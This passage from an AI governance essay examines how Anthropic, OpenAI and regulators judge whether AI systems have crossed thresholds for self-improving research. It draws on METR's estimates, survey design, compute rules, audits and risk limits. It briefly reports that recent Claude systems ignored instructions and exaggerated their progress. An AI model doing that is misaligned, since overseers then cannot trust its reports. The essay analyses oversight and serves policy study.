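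METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before came from an 11-week investigation with about 15 staff interviews. Most of the public evidence is the capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure. The figure varies even more with the choice of method. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included systems from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

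The new data also weakened Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public systems alone could support that claim, but not once the unreleased ones are included. Outside experts were also wrong. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

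Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on how one reads the rule. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone has raised it to roughly 1.8 times the old rate. That is too little if AI must double the pace by itself, as Anthropic's September wording ("AI-attributable 2× acceleration") suggests, but it is enough if the total must double and AI is plausibly the main cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, reads the rule the second way and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She also reports that Anthropic told investors in early November it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

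Days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again ruled that its model was below the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to this ruling coming so soon after METR's findings. He described such assessments as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", though he thinks most of them lead to good decisions.

The outside assessment published with the release was already out of date. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers but still unlikely to fully automate AI research. METR had made these observations by September 23, before it finished investigating the company's pace, and referred readers to the later study.

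Tying these rulings to public releases is also a problem, because an AI system can speed up research as soon as the company's staff start using it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an internal system in August, "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than its best public one and which it did not plan to release. A better policy would require a ruling before a system is widely used inside the company.

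### OpenAI's graded levels

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), divides the same danger into levels. A system reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research, or if AI has cut the time needed for a new generation of systems to a fifth of its 2024 level for several months.

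EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, below that level. OpenAI's thresholds differ from Anthropic's, so this rating doesn't show that Astra is better at research than Mythos 5.2. Under the 2025 definitions, High is easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold, while Critical requires a fivefold acceleration, compared with twofold for Anthropic's threshold. If Anthropic's staff are even roughly right about how much AI helps them, Anthropic's systems would probably count as High.

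With two levels, a company can strengthen its safeguards when AI becomes a major help to researchers, well before AI could replace them. Anthropic's researchers instead had to judge whether a system was "close" to replacing them, which is much harder to observe than whether it already helps.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the tests OpenAI used to assess the High level of self-improvement. It also has sections on tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but none for the Critical level of self-improvement. If OpenAI has no such tests, it may soon have to decide mainly by judgment, as Anthropic does, whether a model can fully automate AI research.

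### What staff can judge and what they can't

The companies have good reasons to rely on judgment here. Recent Claude systems beat the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tests but still ignored instructions and exaggerated their progress. Anyone using a formal model that treated those scores as proof of automation would have concluded far too early that the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic also keeps some of its most informative evidence secret because it could help competitors, so only insiders can weigh all of it.

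Staff are particularly good at noticing failures that tests with clear scores miss. A researcher who gives a system an open-ended project can see that it has chosen the wrong measure of success or overlooked an important result, and she often finds out within days whether its work was good. Outside testers saw similar faults in June, when METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of the system's abilities, but on an open-ended research task the system made poor choices about which measures and information to focus on.

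The same researcher can't see how fast her company would be progressing without AI, and she can't easily tell why progress has sped up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also doubted that staff could estimate what a system might do with better tools, especially if they had spent little time with it.

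### The scoring sheet applied

The two parts of Anthropic's rule need separate scores:

| Question | Feedback | Overlap | Decomposability | Measurability | Time | Similarity | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI replace the researchers? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | structured judgment |
| Has AI dramatically accelerated progress? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | structured judgment |

The replacement question gets the same scores as other rulings on capability thresholds. Staff get plenty of feedback on single tasks, but nobody has yet seen an AI system do a researcher's whole job, so feedback on the question itself scores 0. The acceleration question scores higher because the company can measure its pace continuously, although it gets the answer months late.

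Raising acceleration's decomposability score from 1 to 2 would be enough to switch the method to a formal model. Specialists already know the main parts (AI assistance, staff and computing power), but they have to guess how much each contributes. Anthropic could improve those guesses by randomly assigning some research tasks to be done without AI, as METR did with programmers, and by recording how long projects wait for computing power.

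Neither question has the feedback score of 2 that the sheet requires for relying on overall impressions. Anthropic's survey was a step toward structured judgment. But after seeing the answers, the company chose whom to question again, which a procedure fixed in advance should not allow.

### A better survey

METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, more detail about how respondents had used the system, and either an answer such as "below 1%" or a free choice of percentage. Anthropic could build on this as follows:

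1. **Wording.** The survey has a neutral title and asks about events that people can observe. One question might be: "If the system received the next ten tasks planned for a new researcher on your team, how many would the team leader accept without asking a person to redo them?"
2. **Sample.** Staff draw perhaps 60 researchers at random and record how many hours each has used the system. If the same share as before declined to answer "unlikely", the 95% range would narrow from 14–56% to about 21–44%. A few outside evaluators should answer too, since colleagues may share the same errors.
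3. **Probability scale.** Respondents may give any percentage, including fractions of 1%. Before the survey opens, the company decides how to combine the answers and what result would trigger stronger safeguards.
4. **Follow-up.** Someone who hasn't seen the answers questions either every respondent or a random selection, so that errors in both directions have the same chance of correction.
5. **Later scoring.** After three months, staff record what happened and score each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 40% scores 0.16 and one of 1% scores 0.0001, where lower is better. If it did happen, they score 0.36 and 0.98.

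Each ruling gives only one outcome to check forecasts against, however many people make them, so the survey should also ask researchers to predict how the system will do on 20 or so specific tasks, which the company will then give it. After a few rulings, the company would know which researchers can predict what a new system will do.

The same kind of scoring would work for the pace of progress. When Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump, it could have written down how fast it expected the index to rise over the next two months, counting unreleased systems. By November, it could have compared that forecast with METR's figures.

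## Choosing methods for public rules on AI

Anthropic could rely mainly on its researchers' experience because it was ruling on its own systems. A government sets rules for every company and has to justify them to companies that disagree, to courts and to the public. So it may reasonably choose a different method given the same evidence, and sometimes a less accurate one.

Suppose officials judge each new AI system individually and are right 85% of the time, while a published formula is right 80% of the time. If two officials make their mistakes independently, they will give opposite answers about the same system in about 26% of cases (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). How the government treats a company would then depend partly on which official reviewed its system. The formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. A company can work out that answer before it spends money on training, and it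 can appeal by showing that an input is wrong. These advantages may be worth five points of accuracy when mistakes are easy to correct, but probably not when a mistake could kill thousands of people.

Explicit rules also leave teams less room to understate risks when it suits them. Murphy and Matthews point out that teams have an incentive to call a risk manageable, because a higher rating can delay a launch or require spending on safeguards. They propose replacing such ratings with 64 factors that someone can verify. For example, the assessor records whether anyone has tested a system for bias, rather than estimating how likely it is to make biased decisions. They wrote the list for organizations outside the AI industry, but a regulator could use the same idea.

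However, companies can game a published rule more easily because they know what to aim for. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming while giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors. A regulator could partly do both by publishing a test's passing score and the kinds of task it includes, but keeping the tasks themselves secret until the test is over.

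### Training compute as a fixed rule

The best-known fixed rules for AI are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

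The rule leaves some room for judgment. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold after considering factors such as its test results and number of users.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct under the title *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

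Companies can estimate compute before training begins, without judging how dangerous the model is. A common approximation multiplies 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

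But the same amount of compute yields more capability each year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At eight months per halving, a tenfold reduction takes about 27 months, though the interval implies a range of 17 to 47 months. At the eight-month rate, a level of ability that took 10^26 operations when California adopted its law in September 2025 would take about 10^25 by the end of 2027.

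Training compute also doesn't account for every source of a model's ability. A company can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or give a model more time to work on each answer once it is trained. The threshold can also cover too many models as computing gets cheaper. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

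Legislatures are slow to correct such problems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI can be transformed in the several years Congress may take to act. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. Compute is a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe, but it is still a reasonable way to decide which companies must carry out a detailed assessment, because a mistake there usually results only in an unnecessary assessment or a missed one.

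### Laws that require a risk estimate

A law can instead require companies to estimate the risk themselves. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 binds companies that train models above its compute threshold and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
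|---|---|---|
| Main demand | model the path to each systemic risk, then estimate its probability and severity | publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Risks covered | at least weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds |
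| Form of the estimate | numbers, words or a mixture | the company decides |
| Acceptable level of risk | the company sets and justifies it | the company sets its own thresholds |

The Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods, but the field has not agreed on what those are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most standards for managing AI risks predate general-purpose systems, and that newer safety practices often conflict with established risk management. One company could therefore rate a cyber risk "moderate" while another estimates a 2% to 5% chance of €1 billion in damage, and the regulator couldn't tell which company's AI model was more dangerous.

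SB 53 specifies the amount of harm but not its probability. The law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of 50 deaths, which could mean a chance of one in ten or one in 10,000. Companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. If a company promises to stop at a 70% score on a hacking test and continues past that score, the violation is easy to prove, but a promise to "consider all relevant evidence" is almost impossible to break.

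SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries matter most for systems that speed up AI research.

### Official discretion and the June withdrawal

In June 2026, the US government relied on official judgment instead. President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government see powerful models before their release. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review, which the signed order cut to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

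The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

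Discretion let officials act within days, on evidence that no legislator could have foreseen. A compute threshold could not have done this, since it does not reflect dangers discovered after training. If the models posed an urgent danger, a 19-day withdrawal was a reversible way to gain time.

The episode falls short of the other requirements of a public decision. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without a published standard, a company can't predict whether its next model will face the same treatment, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently because their models differed. Outsiders also can't judge whether the withdrawal prevented anything.

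A few procedural limits would slow emergency orders only slightly. An order could expire after 14 days unless the agency states its evidence and what the company must fix. If the evidence is secret, a judge or inspector with security clearance could review it. The agency would also record what it expected to happen without the order, so others could later check its judgment.

### What bank regulators learned about simple rules

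Bank regulators have a longer record of choosing between simple and complex rules. From the 1990s, they increasingly let banks use detailed risk models to calculate how much capital (owners' money available to absorb losses) they needed. In *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), David Aikman and colleagues, including psychologists and Bank of England economists, tested whether this complexity helped.

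In tests using simulations and historical data, simple methods of setting capital requirements sometimes did better than complex ones, especially when data were scarce or when extreme losses were fairly likely. Complex models have more quantities to estimate, so a short or unusually calm history can distort their results more.

They then examined 116 banks from around the world, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, to see which measures would have identified the banks that failed in the financial crisis. Simple indicators often did better than complex ones. For these banks, the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets, did better than ratios that adjusted each asset for its estimated risk.

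Aikman and colleagues also combined four indicators in a short series of yes-or-no questions. The first question flagged any bank with a leverage ratio below 4.1%, whatever its other figures were. The others concerned the market value of the bank's capital, its borrowing from financial markets and its loans compared with its deposits. This procedure flagged 82% of the banks that failed, but also half of those that survived. It performed about as well as statistical regressions that used more information.

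A method with so many false alarms could be a good way to choose which banks to inspect, but it would be a terrible way to choose which to close. The evidence also comes from a single crisis, and the cutoffs reflect what happened in it. The warning system did not exist in 2006, so banks had little reason to adapt to it.

Firms adapt once a rule is in force. Under a leverage rule of 4%, a bank with $100 billion in assets needs $4 billion in capital whether it holds safe government bonds or speculative loans, so it may swap the bonds for loans that pay more. Complex rules don't solve this, because a bank that calculates its own risk can choose assumptions that make its assets look safe. International banking standards now combine a minimum leverage ratio of 3% with capital requirements that depend on risk.

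AI regulators could combine rules in the same way. A company might stay just below a compute threshold or choose optimistic inputs for its risk model, but it is harder to do both while also passing secret tests for dangerous abilities. AI regulators would have less evidence than the bank researchers, who could check their rules against dozens of failures, because there have been no comparable AI catastrophes.

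### Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Governments sometimes have to act while experts disagree about which model of the danger is right. One method for this situation is robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organization RAND developed for long-term policy. Analysts test several policies under many different sets of assumptions, without first choosing a single best forecast. They look for the conditions in which each policy fails badly, then modify the most promising one.

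In the invented example below, each figure is a policy's total yearly cost in billions of dollars, including the harm from AI and the cost of delayed or canceled products.

| Policy | AI adds little harm | Frequent moderate attacks | One enormous attack is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirements | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Safeguards required above a test score | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| License required for every release | 15 | 12 | 10 |

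Analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is how much more a policy costs than the cheapest one under the same assumptions. Having no requirements leads to a regret of 0 in the first column but 50 in the last (60 − 10). The largest regret for licensing is 14. Requiring safeguards above a test score is the cheapest policy in only one column, but its regret is never more than 8.

The analysis can also show how much of the disagreement matters. Suppose officials rule out the middle column and argue only about the chance that an enormous attack is plausible. The test-score policy has the lowest expected cost whenever that chance is between about 7% and 58%. An expert who says 10% and one who says 50% should therefore support the same policy, and officials don't have to decide which is right.

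This method depends on which models people choose, and adding an extreme one can change which policy has the smallest maximum regret. Company lobbyists and safety campaigners would both have reasons to propose models that favor their side. All the models could also leave out the same danger. A regulator should publish the full set of models, invite outsiders to add to it and show which assumptions would reverse the decision.

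### Should the law set a numerical limit on risk?

Some researchers want governments to set a limit on AI risk, such as a maximum yearly chance that a model contributes to a given number of deaths. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories of expected harm, each with safeguards that a company must apply. For instance, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Companies would classify a system repeatedly, from before training until after its release.

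Their main argument is that a risk estimate describes the danger itself, whereas a test score describes only an ability that might contribute to it. Risk estimates also let the public see the total risk companies are taking. Suppose a law allowed each model a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and six companies each had four models in use. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 21% (1 − 0.99^24), even if every company complied with the law.

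*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a limit could work. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with levels of risk society had agreed to tolerate. Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet give many such guarantees, because they don't design an AI model's inner workings part by part, as engineers do with a reactor.

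The main objection to a legal risk limit is that the estimates are too uncertain to enforce it. In the earlier example of a model and a panel that disagreed about a $1 billion cyberattack, the combined estimate had a median of 6.3% but a mean of about 11%, so whether the AI system met a 10% limit would depend on which figure was used. The law would have to specify the median or the mean, and even then a small change in an expert's stated uncertainty could reverse the result.

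A limit also gives companies a strong reason to produce low estimates, and there is no record of catastrophes to test those estimates against. An auditor can check the arithmetic and the sources but may still be unable to show that an estimate of 2% should have been 8%.

Caputo and colleagues accept much of this. They think cyberattacks are a good candidate for numerical limits because past attacks provide a baseline, reporting systems already exist, and minor harms should appear before major ones. That last reason looks weaker after AI hacking advanced rapidly in 2026. For loss of control, they think severity is currently too hard to estimate, and for damage to fundamental rights, they doubt that numbers make sense at all. Where estimates are too uncertain, they recommend describing a set of harmful scenarios and basing the categories on those.

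In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in which companies would use a numerical risk limit to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on those thresholds. This seems the best use of such limits for now. If regulators decide to tolerate a 1% chance of a $1 billion attack, specialists can argue about which hacking score corresponds to that risk, and companies will know in advance which score triggers stronger safeguards. Their argument won't produce an exact answer, but it takes place in public and before anyone has a product to defend.

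Deciding what risk society should tolerate is a separate question. Caputo and colleagues call it a political one that governments have so far left to AI companies, and Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave it to policymakers.

### Who measures and who judges under the newest proposals

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight that six companies agreed to in the White House accord of September 2026. They are controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

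The companies must hire their auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that no date is set for the auditors to finish. Hiring an auditor a month before the standards are due could be useful if the auditor helps test drafts, but there is a danger that companies will write standards they already meet.

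In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the overall pace of development. The commentator Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that an agency could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Amodei had earlier considered capping the compute companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers to block models that reach a dangerous level of ability without matching safeguards.

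Both plans need measurement and judgment, at different points:

| Element | What people can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accord: controls and audits | whether a control catches planted test cases | whether the controls cover the right dangers |
| Accord: board committee | whether staff fixed the problems auditors found | whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Amodei: ability thresholds | scores on tests | whether the safeguards match the ability |
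| Amodei: waiting period | days since training ended | whether the new model is advanced enough to count |

Auditors will reach very different levels of certainty. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and at the lower ones auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point, with the leading companies moving to the second soon. Auditors can't yet provide the top two, and only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company. A public statement that a company "passed its audit" is therefore uninformative unless it includes the level.

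Auditors also need rules. An auditor argues for them in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), saying that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The writer has a business interest in the outcome, but Brundage and colleagues reach similar conclusions. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and a separate body to hold auditors accountable, and they want to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which could happen within days for a frequently updated AI system.

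People disagree most about who should make the final judgment. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down. The same concern applies to thresholds in the new plan. An agency needs evidence from the leading company, which knows the most about what its systems can do, but a threshold that suits that company could hold back its rivals. The agency should therefore set the threshold itself and publish its reasons.

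An agency could start with a guess for the waiting period and adjust it using evidence. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a more advanced model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law, according to Parekh. An agency could begin with 60 days and have evaluators record when they find each serious problem. It could shorten the wait if they find almost all of the problems in the first 30 days for several models in a row, and should lengthen it if they are still finding new ones on day 55.
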